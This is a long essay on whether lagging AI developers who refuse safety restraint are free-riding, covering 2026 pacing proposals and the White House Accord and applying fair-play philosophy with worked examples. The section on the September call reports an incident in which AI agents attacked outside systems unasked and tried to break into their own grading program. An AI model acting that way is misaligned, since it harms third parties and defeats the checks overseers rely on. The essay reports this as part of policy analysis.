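# When AI developers who lag behind refuse safety restraint: free-riding or fair objection

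## The accusation against laggards and the restraint they refuse

In AI policy, restraint is any limit that a developer accepts for safety's sake on how fast it builds, what it trains or what it releases. A company that holds back a model loses sales and gives its rivals time, while everyone, including those rivals, benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe. Leading AI companies increasingly want the whole field to accept such limits, but some of the developers and states that lag behind them refuse. Critics accuse the refusers of free-riding, which means benefiting from other developers' restraint without sharing the burden. The refusers reply that if the whole field slows down together, the same companies and countries stay in front.

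Proposals to slow AI down go back at least to 2023, but the leading companies began asking for limits on themselves only in the autumn of 2026.

### The September call for pacing

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors, a process the field calls recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt,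 but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

The plan has three steps, and each needs the agreement of more parties than the one before:

1. Embedded evaluators. Outside inspectors work inside each leading company with roughly the access of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
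2. Coordination among companies in democracies. These companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, Amodei notes, and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, and to find ways of verifying that everyone keeps them.

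Inspection comes first because a promise to go slowly is worth little if no outsider can check it. Anthropic committed to inspection immediately and unilaterally.

Amodei also explained that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the day. They can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He added that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A leading company can read that phrase as reassurance that it won't lose ground by slowing down if others slow down too. A company or country further back can read it as a plan under which it stays behind.

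Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders answered within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of these replies settled details such as what "slow" would mean or who would measure it. Berkowitz also reports that nothing similar was happening in China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the call was a bid for regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern.

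### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term President Trump has adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists those who signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the others use.

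The signatories promised four layers of control, each checking the one below. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release, with special attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes a further requirement that the company ensure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team verifies that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the faults it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports on all this work and ensures that the repairs happen. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they left open the possibility that Congress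 might later make the four layers law.

According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the Accord includes no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in that day's announcements. None of the Accord's four layers limits speed, so a company could satisfy all of them and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

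It is also unclear how much the signatories gave up. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, observes that they already followed several of the practices before they signed. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and so did Zuckerberg. Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, and he thinks that responsibility belongs to them.

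### The November outline, and what Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Amodei moved from voluntary promises to law. A statute would differ from the Accord in one way that matters a good deal to laggards: it would bind companies that never volunteered. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the three steps, with American export controls on China kept in place, and then sketched legislation on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposals at length. Companies would have to

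- assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or put one to use internally, and publish serious incidents;
- submit their models to testing by government agencies or by outside organizations that the government licenses;
- admit embedded evaluators;
- wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the models that come after it;
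- accept that the government may block the training or release of a model whose capabilities have outrun its safety.

The waiting period is the most novel of these. It targets recursive self-improvement by making a company that has a stronger model wait before that model starts work on its successor. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants federal law to set a floor that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause even when they have followed the rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes both positions with approval.

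Anthropic did some of this without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had brought in embedded evaluators and paused model launches. It would also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for capabilities research. It had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

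Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that seems a fair description of what Anthropic puts at risk commercially. But the delay gains everyone else little time in a model by Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while the training run waits, though he suspects that the model slightly understates the effect. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic's rule stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. A 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 with no exceptions for small improvements, would postpone it by about two months. These are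 medians of wide distributions, so the exact figures are unreliable. But they help distinguish what a developer gives up by accepting restraint from how much safety that restraint produces, which the dispute tends to conflate.

Other leaders also kept asking for limits. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman called for a cap on how smart superintelligent systems may become relative to people, which would rise as confidence in safety measures grew. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, asks why the head of OpenAI needs anyone else to act. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list Google DeepMind among the companies that pleaded for strict limits that day.

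### Who is ahead, and by how much

At the end of 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest public models and trade places every few months. The laggards are the developers who are behind but still building. They include Chinese developers and smaller American and European companies. The Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and these trail the leaders by some months. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they are not laggards in this sense, though restraint elsewhere affects them.

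A gap of months is short compared with the time advocates of pacing want. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of those in authoritarian states, above all China. If the leaders slow down by more than their lead, projects that have not slowed down will pass them. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and notes that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. On either estimate, the leaders cannot get all the time they want by themselves. A laggard that refuses restraint therefore not only avoids the burden itself but also limits how much restraint the others can exercise without being overtaken, which is why the leaders mind so much.

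The laggards usually accuse the leaders in turn of pulling up the ladder behind them. The image comes from Friedrich List, a German economist who wrote in 1841 about British trade policy. Britain had built its industry behind tariffs and shipping restrictions, then recommended free trade to countries that had not yet built theirs. List compared this to a man who reaches the summit and "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), by the economist Ha-Joon Chang, argues that today's rich countries did the same to poor ones, pressing on them policies that the rich had not followed at the same stage. The laggards in AI complain that the leaders trained their models quickly and under few rules, and now propose rules for whoever comes next. List's case differs in that German tariffs did not endanger anyone in Britain, whereas the AI leaders say that an unrestrained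 developer endangers everybody.

### Free-riding and public goods

Lower risk of catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because it reaches everyone, whether or not they helped produce it. Such goods give rise to the free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions for it: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute; a member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution; and one member's choice has little effect on the choices of the rest. Each member can then reason that if the others produce the good, it will arrive anyway, and if they don't, one more contribution won't help. Contributing can mean handing over resources, as with taxes for defense, or holding back, as with limits on pollution and restraint in AI development.

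In a hypothetical example, five developers are building the same dangerous technology. Each developer that holds back gives up 3 units of benefit and lowers the shared risk by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the five, including itself. If all five hold back, each gains 5 units of safety and gives up 3, leaving it 2 units better off. If one drops out, it gains 4 units of safety from the others and gives up nothing, while the other four are left with 1 unit each. Whatever the others do, a developer is 2 units better off dropping out, because it keeps 3 units and loses 1 unit of safety. Every developer therefore has a reason to drop out, but if they all do, each ends up with 0 units instead of 2.

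Suppose that the fifth developer is a laggard, and that it loses 6 units by slowing down because it gives up its chance of catching up as well as some sales. If everyone holds back, it receives 5 units and loses 6, which leaves it worse off than if nobody had. It would still receive 4 units by staying outside, so it would still benefit from the others' restraint. But the encyclopedia treats the free-rider problem as a kind of collective action problem, in which joint action is better *for every member* than no action, and here joint action is worse for the laggard. Leaders and laggards are largely arguing over whether the laggard's loss is closer to 3 or to 6.

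Group size also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Hume's eighteenth-century remark that two neighbors can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, since each sees that the project stops if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people could never manage it. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is closer to the case of the two neighbors. That casts doubt on the third condition, because a large developer's refusal may well change what the others do. If its refusal makes them give up, nobody produces the good, and the encyclopedia says there is then a free-rider problem but no free-riding, because there is nothing to ride on.

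### The principle of fair play

So far this only describes incentives. To say that a free-rider does *wrong* takes a moral principle, and the usual one comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), Hart described an obligation he called "mutuality of restrictions". When several people carry on a joint enterprise according to rules, and limit their own freedom in doing so, they acquire "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited by their submission". Those who benefited owe this to the particular people who held back, because they gained from that restraint and not because they promised anything.

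John Rawls restated the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as the principle of fairness, which says we are not to "gain from the cooperative labors of others without doing our fair share". Philosophers commonly call the idea he shares with Hart the principle of fair play. Rawls attached two conditions. The person must have accepted the benefits voluntarily or made use of the opportunities the arrangement offers, and the arrangement must be just, though philosophers dispute exactly what this second condition requires. Both conditions are hard to apply to AI. Nobody can decline a lower risk of catastrophe, so it is hard to say what would count as accepting it, and the laggards contest whether the arrangement is just.

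The principle turns the accusation against laggards into four questions, which one can put to any particular refusal.

Hart's obligation begins only once others have submitted to shared rules, and one company's restraint, however real, is not yet a joint enterprise of that kind. The leaders can point to evaluators working inside Anthropic, a delayed training run, and six companies that have signed on to common controls. But the Accord has neither penalties nor a speed limit, and the limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's plan are still proposals.

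Hart and Rawls both require that the refuser benefit from the others' restraint. Whether it does may depend on whether it is a rival company, which shares the lower risk and also gains time to catch up, or a country that mainly hopes to use the technology.

Rawls adds the question of whether the terms are fair, which covers both how the rules divide the burden and who helped make them.

The accusation depends on whether the refusal is sincere, though neither philosopher puts it this way. An objector refuses a scheme because its terms, or the way it was made, are unfair, and would do a fair share under fair ones. A free-rider can make the same complaint. Hume thought that in any large joint project each member "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". A complaint about unfair terms can serve as that pretext whether or not the terms are unfair.

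## What unfair terms release a refuser from

Hart's version of fair play did not require the shared rules to be fair. Rawls added that requirement, and a laggard's answer to the charge of free-riding depends heavily on it. If a scheme must be just before anyone owes it support, a developer that finds one unfair rule in a plan for restraint may owe the plan nothing. If fairness doesn't matter, the developer must follow whatever rules the leaders wrote. Most philosophers who have worked on the problem take different positions between these two.

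### Rawls's reason, and the mafia

Rawls offered little in defense of his condition. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, finds only a remark about suitable background conditions and a comparison with promises. An extorted promise is void from the start, and Rawls suggested that an obligation to an unjust institution is void in the same way. Simmons replies that extortion voids a promise because the victim had no real choice, whereas people can freely take benefits from an unjust scheme. For example, someone might happily join a tennis club knowing that it overcharges its junior members.

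Simmons then tries to build better arguments for Rawls. One is that nobody can have a duty to help with something wrong. But that would rule out every immoral scheme, including cruel ones, whereas Rawls mentioned only justice. It also fits poorly with what seems to create the duty, which is that other people gave something up and you gained by it. Criminals can gain from each other's sacrifices too. *Free Riders Play Fair* (Takikawa 2012) describes the lazy member of a mafia, whose associates may well call him unfair. Similarly, if several firms agree to keep prices high and one quietly undercuts the rest, it sells more because the others are keeping their word. It therefore cheats them, even though the cartel ought not to exist and customers welcome the lower price.

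Defenders of the condition can reply in a few ways. Takikawa suggests that the idle mafioso is unfair without being unjust, since he is right to stay out of crime and may even have a duty to. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, compares fair play with consent. If a hired killer takes the money and then refuses to kill, we can say that the contract never created an obligation, or that it created one which the duty not to murder easily outweighs. We don't conclude that agreements can't create duties, and Tosi thinks we should treat fair play the same way. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which of the two answers is correct. A laggard facing an unjust scheme may therefore owe the leaders nothing, or owe them something that weightier considerations may override.

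A more useful reply is to consider what the refuser is doing. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, accepts that gangsters can free-ride on their own extortion rackets. A gangster who slacks off while his partners take the risks isn't protesting against extortion. So Cullity requires that the refuser raise a legitimate moral objection by refusing, not just that someone could raise one.

In a later article, *Public Goods and Fairness* (2008), Cullity also distinguishes taking a good from merely receiving it. Someone who takes from an objectionable scheme may be exploiting the trust of the people who run it, but someone who refuses to pay for a good that reached him whether he liked it or not, and that nobody should have produced, is not. Developers benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe whether they like it or not. The mafia case therefore bears mostly on insiders, such as a signatory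 of the White House Accord that broke its word, and much less on a developer that never signed anything.

The other argument Simmons considers for Rawls's condition is that it seems wrong to demand a full contribution from someone who gets less than a fair share of a scheme's benefits. Simmons agrees, but points out that this excuses only the people the scheme treats badly. Rawls's condition, read literally, would excuse everyone, including those the scheme favors. A leading developer that contributes too little could then cite the laggards' mistreatment as a reason to contribute nothing.

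### Cullity's and Arneson's conditions

Cullity starts from a passenger who rides a bus without paying, on a system that trusts people to buy tickets. The bus runs anyway and no one is worse off, so what has she done wrong? His answer is that she claims a privilege for herself while relying on others not to claim it. He thinks the same can be true of someone who never asked for the benefit, and he sets three conditions for calling a refusal unfair:

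1. Taking part must be a net benefit to the refuser, so that she is better off with the good and its cost than with neither.
2. If everyone treated all similar demands as binding, practically everyone must not end up worse off.
3. The refuser must not be raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The net benefit to a refuser includes any harm the scheme does him and leaves out benefits that come from other people's failure to comply. Cullity imagines fishermen who agree to clean up their lake. If the cleaning makes the water unsafe for one man's family to drink, that harm counts in his favor, because the others have to justify it or compensate him. Now suppose the rules completely ban a chemical that is poisoning the fish, but the fish would die without a little of it. The lake then recovers only because some fishermen break the rule, and a man who breaks it too can say that he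 owes more to the rule-breakers than to the rule-keepers. A laggard could say something similar if safety research turned out to depend on models that unrestrained developers kept producing.

The second condition rules out demands from people who do you an unrequested favor and then bill you, since commerce would collapse if everyone had to pay such bills. It probably doesn't help laggards much, because a general practice of contributing fair shares toward preventing catastrophes wouldn't leave practically everyone worse off. They have to rely mostly on the third condition, which is broader than Rawls's because it covers objections that a scheme is wasteful, cruel or degrading, as well as unjust.

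Richard Arneson, another defender of fair play, wrote fair division directly into his version of 1982. On that version, which Cullity quotes, the people who contribute have a right to contributions from the other beneficiaries only if

- the good is worth its cost to each recipient;
- the scheme divides its burdens fairly;
- private rewards could not secure enough voluntary contributions;
- people either accept the good voluntarily or have no way of choosing whether to accept it.

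Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, adds that a scheme must be "good enough". If it blocks a much better one, he counts it as harmful and thinks it creates no obligations. Laggards who say they want different rules rather than no rules could use this point, but they would have to show that the better scheme is a real possibility.

Neither philosopher settles how fair the terms must be before refusing them is wrong. Cullity's 2008 article rejects the idea that the division of burdens and benefits must be perfectly fair. According to Tosi, Arneson has since argued for a stricter condition than Cullity's, that the rules must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one participant better off without making another worse off. This demanding test of waste is a poor test of fairness, because a grossly lopsided division can pass it. Shifting burdens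 from a laggard who bears too much to a leader who bears too little would make the leader worse off.

### Three complaints that people run together

A lagging developer that calls a restraint scheme unfair may mean that the scheme should not exist, that it divides the burdens unfairly, or that others made it without consulting those who must obey it. Each complaint needs its own evidence and, if true, would release the developer from something different.

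Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a complaint about the rules' existence. If the rules mainly protect the leading companies from competition, they resemble a cartel and harm customers as well as rivals. Cullity observes that when an objection of this sort is sound, everyone ought to refuse, so the refuser isn't claiming a special privilege. A laggard therefore can't consistently make this complaint while hoping that the leaders will keep restraining themselves. The complaint is hard to sustain against restraint in general, since a lower risk of catastrophe is plainly worth having, but much easier to sustain against a particular rule that does little for safety and helps the leading companies a lot.

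Only the developers that a scheme burdens too heavily can complain about unfair burdens, and their complaint depends on what we count as part of the scheme. Tosi uses the example of a high school basketball game. Two teams can play fair even if one school is much richer than the other, but not if one team has to shoot at a smaller rim. By that standard, the leaders' advantage in chips and money is outside the scheme and doesn't make it unfair, but a rule that demands more of laggards does. A rule that freezes all developers at their current level is harder to judge, because it is the same for everyone but makes a temporary lead permanent.

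The complaint about being left out of setting the terms is procedural, and it can hold even when the burdens are fair. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, the political theorist Klosko (2025) imagines Clara, whose neighbors spend a weekend trimming the trees on her street and then demand that she paint the firehouse red. The trimmed trees may be worth more to her than the effort of painting, and that effort may match theirs. Klosko still thinks the demand is unfair, because the neighbors chose work that suited them and then chose her work too. He adds that people who set terms without you will probably also set terms that are worse for you.

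Arneson, by contrast, holds that anyone may start a cooperative scheme without special permission, and gives the example of village farmers who organize a watch against bandits. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, since a right to start a scheme need not include a right to decide alone what everyone else must contribute. A few leading companies may start restraining themselves without asking anyone, but they need a stronger justification to set their competitors' obligations.

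A developer that is assigned exactly its fair share of the burden, under rules it had no part in writing, has a procedural complaint, but that complaint doesn't reduce its share. It seems to have a claim to a hearing, and to new terms if the hearing goes its way. A good procedure doesn't excuse every result, either. Cullity allows that people may sometimes ignore a decision they reached fairly if it is bad enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there must be some limits on when majorities may take resources from a dissenting minority.

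This complaint is much stronger against some plans for restraint than others. The Accord imposes no obligations on companies that didn't sign it. Amodei's proposed law would bind them, but Congress would have to pass it, and the people who run American start-ups can lobby and vote. A Chinese developer can do neither, and the terms would reach it only through a bargain between governments or pressure from abroad.

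### How much an unfair term cancels

In a simple example, two leading developers and two laggards are considering a scheme of restraint that would give each of them a benefit of 10 and impose a total burden of 16. An equal share of the burden would be 4, which would leave each developer 6 ahead. But the leaders write rules that assign 7 to each laggard and 1 to each leader. Each laggard would still be 3 ahead, and each leader would be 9 ahead. The question is what a laggard owes under these rules.

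On the strictest reading of Rawls or of Arneson's 1982 principle, the laggard owes 0, because fair play creates no duty when a scheme divides its burdens unfairly. But a required contribution of 4.10, barely above the fair share of 4, would release the laggard just as completely. The remedy is also excessive, since a laggard that rightly objects to contributing 7 when it should contribute 4 ends up contributing nothing, and it still enjoys whatever the others produce if they carry on.

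Tosi reports that defenders of fair play more commonly ask for rules that are *reasonably* fair. Rawls wrote elsewhere in *A Theory of Justice* that citizens should put up with some laws that treat them unjustly, provided the burden is never too heavy and evens out in the long run. By this standard, a laggard would still owe the 4.10. But a laggard would never owe just part of a charge, only all of it below the threshold and nothing above. A charge seven times the leaders' is surely above any sensible threshold, and it would never even out if the same developers always bore the larger charge.

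Simmons thinks that people owe a share of a scheme's burdens in proportion to the benefits it allots them. Here all four get 10, so each owes 4. The laggard may withhold only the excess of 3, and the same reasoning raises the leaders' burden from 1 to 4. Arguments about free-riding tend to omit this second result, but it matters because a leader that wrote the rules can obey all of them and still bear less than its share.

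One could also hold that the laggard owes the full 7, because it gains 10 and so is still better off than it would be without the scheme. A charge of 7 meets Cullity's first condition and a similar one in Klosko, although Cullity and Klosko each set further conditions. As a general rule, however, this view gives far too much power to whoever writes the terms. The leaders could charge each laggard 8 and themselves nothing, and each laggard would owe the 8 because it would still be 2 ahead. The view is most convincing when someone takes a benefit knowing what it costs. In Cullity's example, a person joins a time-share scheme, enjoys the holiday and then refuses to pay because other members are being overcharged, when it is too late to complain. Developers don't choose to receive a lower risk of catastrophe in that way.

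For a complaint purely about how burdens are divided, Simmons's answer seems the best of these because it corrects the unfairness and goes no further. But someone still has to decide that the fair share is 4. Tosi argues that fair play means following a scheme's rules, not making whatever return you consider suitable, just as a party to a contract can't substitute a different payment of equal value. Klosko points to evidence that people judge their own contributions too kindly and confuse what suits them with what is fair, and he notes that the people who run a scheme do the same. He proposes settling disputed shares by a democratic vote, since a more careful calculation by either side would persuade only that side.

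These are good reasons to distrust a laggard that works out its own discount in private. They count less against one that offers to accept whatever a body representing both sides decides. They also don't support the figure of 7, which the leaders worked out by themselves too.

Simmons concedes that proportional shares won't work in practice when people can't divide a burden unequally. A developer could wait 30 days before using a new model for research while others wait 60, but it can't publish half of an open-weight release. When the burden is a ban, the laggard and the leaders may have to adjust their shares another way, such as by compensating whoever loses most.

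### When a contribution does no good

The example doesn't yet specify how the benefit changes when someone contributes less. In the first case, the benefit grows steadily, with each of the 16 units giving every developer 0.625. In the second, there is no benefit until the developers have contributed all 16 units, and they don't get their contributions back if they fall short. (Restraint would be hard to return anyway, since a company can't recover the months it spent waiting.) The table gives the net result for each laggard and each leader.

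| Each laggard pays | Each leader pays | Total | Net result if the benefit grows steadily (laggard / leader) | Net result if all 16 are needed (laggard / leader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 16 | 3 / 9 | 3 / 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 2.25 / 5.25 | −4 / −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 / 0.25 | 0 / −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |

When the benefit grows steadily, a payment of 4 always does some good, so Simmons's figure makes sense even if the leaders won't pay more. If one laggard cuts its payment from 7 to 4 while the other keeps paying 7, the one that cuts does better, ending 4.125 ahead. But if both cut, each ends only 2.25 ahead, which is worse than under the unfair terms. Each deduction may be justified, but the laggards still lose if both make it, unless the leaders pay the difference.

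When all 16 are needed, a laggard's contribution of 4 achieves nothing as long as the leaders contribute only 1. In his 2011 notes, Arneson concludes that it isn't unfair to withhold a contribution that burdens the contributor and benefits nobody. His example is an inefficient scheme for rationing a town's water. On the partial view, the laggard therefore owes 4 if the leaders raise their own contributions to 4, and owes nothing until then. Until they do, it contributes 0, as it would under full release, but it must be ready to contribute its 4. If it insisted on contributing only 1 after the leaders had agreed to 4, it would be a hold-out, meaning one who refuses a scheme it could fairly join in order to get better terms.

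The laggard is not free-riding in this version either. Klosko imagines a country that can defend itself only if every citizen serves, and says that fair play would not apply there, because nobody could benefit without cooperating. He still thinks everyone should serve, since the alternative is no defense at all. A leader might make the same argument to the laggards, who would be 3 ahead if they paid the 7. The argument is serious, but it counts equally against the leaders. They can save the scheme by paying 4 each and still be 6 ahead, and if they refuse, they are letting it fail to keep an unfair advantage.

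The opposite situation, where enough people are already contributing, divides philosophers more sharply. Simmons describes a town that bans evening lawn-watering to keep up its water pressure, although half of the residents could water their lawns without lowering it. He thinks a resident who waters anyway takes advantage of the others. Klosko reaches a similar conclusion by treating the chance not to contribute as a benefit. If an army needs only half of those eligible, the other half get to stay home, and a lottery should choose them because nobody may fairly exempt himself.

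Takikawa disagrees, using the example of three people in a boat that needs two rowers. He argues that the third person may fairly ride without rowing if he gets his place by a fair method, which can sometimes include sitting down first. But in Takikawa's own numbers, each rower gets 2 when the third person rests and 3 when he rows too, so his resting leaves them worse off. Arneson (2013), in *Paternalism and the Principle of Fairness*, says that free-riding is wrong at least when it has this effect on other contributors.

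A laggard may think that a particular rule is useless. Tosi discusses a lifeboat case by the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which the passengers' chosen planner tells everyone to bail out water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves and pay $50 to a friend of his. Huemer thinks fairness requires only the bailing. Tosi replies that people who disagree about what works may cooperate only if each accepts some rules that others favor, and that the boat may otherwise sink. He therefore judges the rules by whether they work as a whole. This is a reasonable argument for accepting a pointless reporting requirement or a waiting period that seems too long. But it assumes a compromise in which each side gives something up, and in the four-developer case the laggards make nearly all the concessions.

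Real proposals for AI contain both kinds of benefit. Embedded evaluators and incident reports probably make things somewhat safer with each developer that accepts them, so a laggard that dislikes part of the package can still do some good by accepting the rest. A long slowdown is closer to the case where all 16 are needed, because the leaders' short lead limits how much they can slow down alone. A small contribution from a laggard may then achieve very little, and both sides have more reason to settle the terms before anyone starts.

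### What a developer owes to outsiders

All of these views concern what a developer owes to others in the scheme, but fair play is only one source of duty. Takikawa distinguishes between obligations that come from what people do or agree to and natural duties, such as the duty to avoid cruelty, which hold regardless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Easter Island, whose people, according to a popular speculation, ruined themselves by using up their natural resources. Those who took without limit could not have complained about one another, since they all did the same, but the last generation could have complained about all of them. Developers that race each other may likewise have no complaint against one another, while the people they put at risk have a strong one. The duty to those people has limits, and it need not require the same restraint as the leaders'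 scheme. But a laggard that trains a dangerous model without precautions can't excuse itself to them by saying that its rivals asked it for 7 when they should have asked for 4.

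## Whether laggards benefit from the leaders' restraint

The accusation that laggards are free-riding depends on whether the leaders' restraint has produced any benefit yet, and on how much of that benefit reaches the laggards.

### Whether a scheme exists yet

*Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance* (Song 2023) lists five conditions that philosophers debate in discussions of fair play. Three are the familiar requirements of benefit, justice and voluntary acceptance. The other two are that people cooperate intentionally and publicly, and that they follow rules most of them must obey for the scheme to work. These two are a reasonable test of whether a scheme exists at all.

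Anthropic's training delay and its 14-day wait fail that test because a single company chose them and can drop them. Song contrasts fair play with doing someone a favor, and Anthropic's restraint is closer to a favor. It may deserve gratitude, and perhaps imitation, but it doesn't create the right that Hart described.

The White House Accord does better because six companies publicly accepted the same controls and audits, which created a scheme for safety checks, though a limited one. No such scheme exists for the speed of AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field deliberately. Amodei's autumn proposals are largely an attempt to supply those tools, but by early December no group of developers had agreed to a speed limit.

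A developer that won't admit auditors is therefore refusing something that several of its competitors have agreed to do, whereas only Anthropic has begun to slow down. Refusing to slow down may still do harm, because it may stop a scheme from starting, but that is a different charge from free-riding and needs evidence that the others would otherwise go ahead. Anthropic itself has doubted the value of acting alone, and a laggard could make much the same argument. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's September essay, reports the company's remark that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

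How much good the existing restraint does also matters. Lifland estimated only two to three days for the training delay. The 14-day wait does more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later.

If the delay makes Anthropic's next model harder to steal and better behaved, other people are safer even if the model arrives almost on time. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. So there is probably already a small benefit, and one company is providing most of it.

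### Three different gains

Critics who say that laggards benefit from the sacrifices others make for safety usually mean that laggards face a lower risk of catastrophe. Laggards receive this benefit whether or not they want it, and the leaders can't withhold it from them.

A laggard that competes with the leaders may also get a chance to catch up. Only rivals gain in this way, and they do so at the leader's expense. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that length. It is less clear what a laggard gains from those six weeks. Customers wait longer for Anthropic's next model, which helps competitors sell theirs. But if Lifland is right that dangerous capabilities are delayed by only a few days, a laggard probably gains much less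 technically than the weeks it gains in the market.

Laggards also catch up when nobody is exercising restraint. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are old for this field, but they come from a period when the leaders were racing. A leader that restrains itself and loses ground therefore can't attribute the whole loss to its restraint or count all of it as a benefit it has given to others.

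Published safety research is a third gain, which a developer can decline, unlike a lower risk of catastrophe. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and job candidates and customers reward companies that behave responsibly. A leader that publishes a technique usually hopes that others will use it. A laggard that uses it to make its own models safer lowers everybody's risk, so it would be odd to call that free-riding. There is more cause to complain about a laggard that ignores the research.

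### What a laggard receives and what it could add

Suppose, using invented figures, the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 6 percent if nobody exercises restraint, 3 percent if only the leaders do, and 1.5 percent if everyone does. Over ten years, the risk would be about 46, 26 and 14 percent, respectively.

While the laggards stay outside, each gets a 3-point reduction in annual risk without restraining itself. If they all joined, everyone's annual risk would fall by another 1.5 points, half of the risk that remains. To see when refusing is free-riding, we can treat the laggards as a single developer and measure the burden of restraint as the number of points of annual risk it would accept to avoid slowing down.

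If the cost is below 1.5, the laggard does better by joining, whatever it thinks about fairness. If the cost is above 4.5, joining leaves it worse off than if nobody had ever exercised restraint, so it is excused under Cullity's requirement of a net benefit. The accusation of free-riding applies between those two figures, where the laggard does better by staying outside but would still gain from a scheme that included it. At a cost of 3, for instance, it is 3 points better off than in a world without restraint if it stays outside, and 1.5 points better off if it joins.

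Having several laggards makes the problem worse. If there are three and each would add 0.5 points by joining, a laggard acting alone gains only 0.5 points from its own restraint, so self-interest justifies a much smaller sacrifice. The upper limit stays at 4.5 because the complete scheme is still worth that much to each of them.

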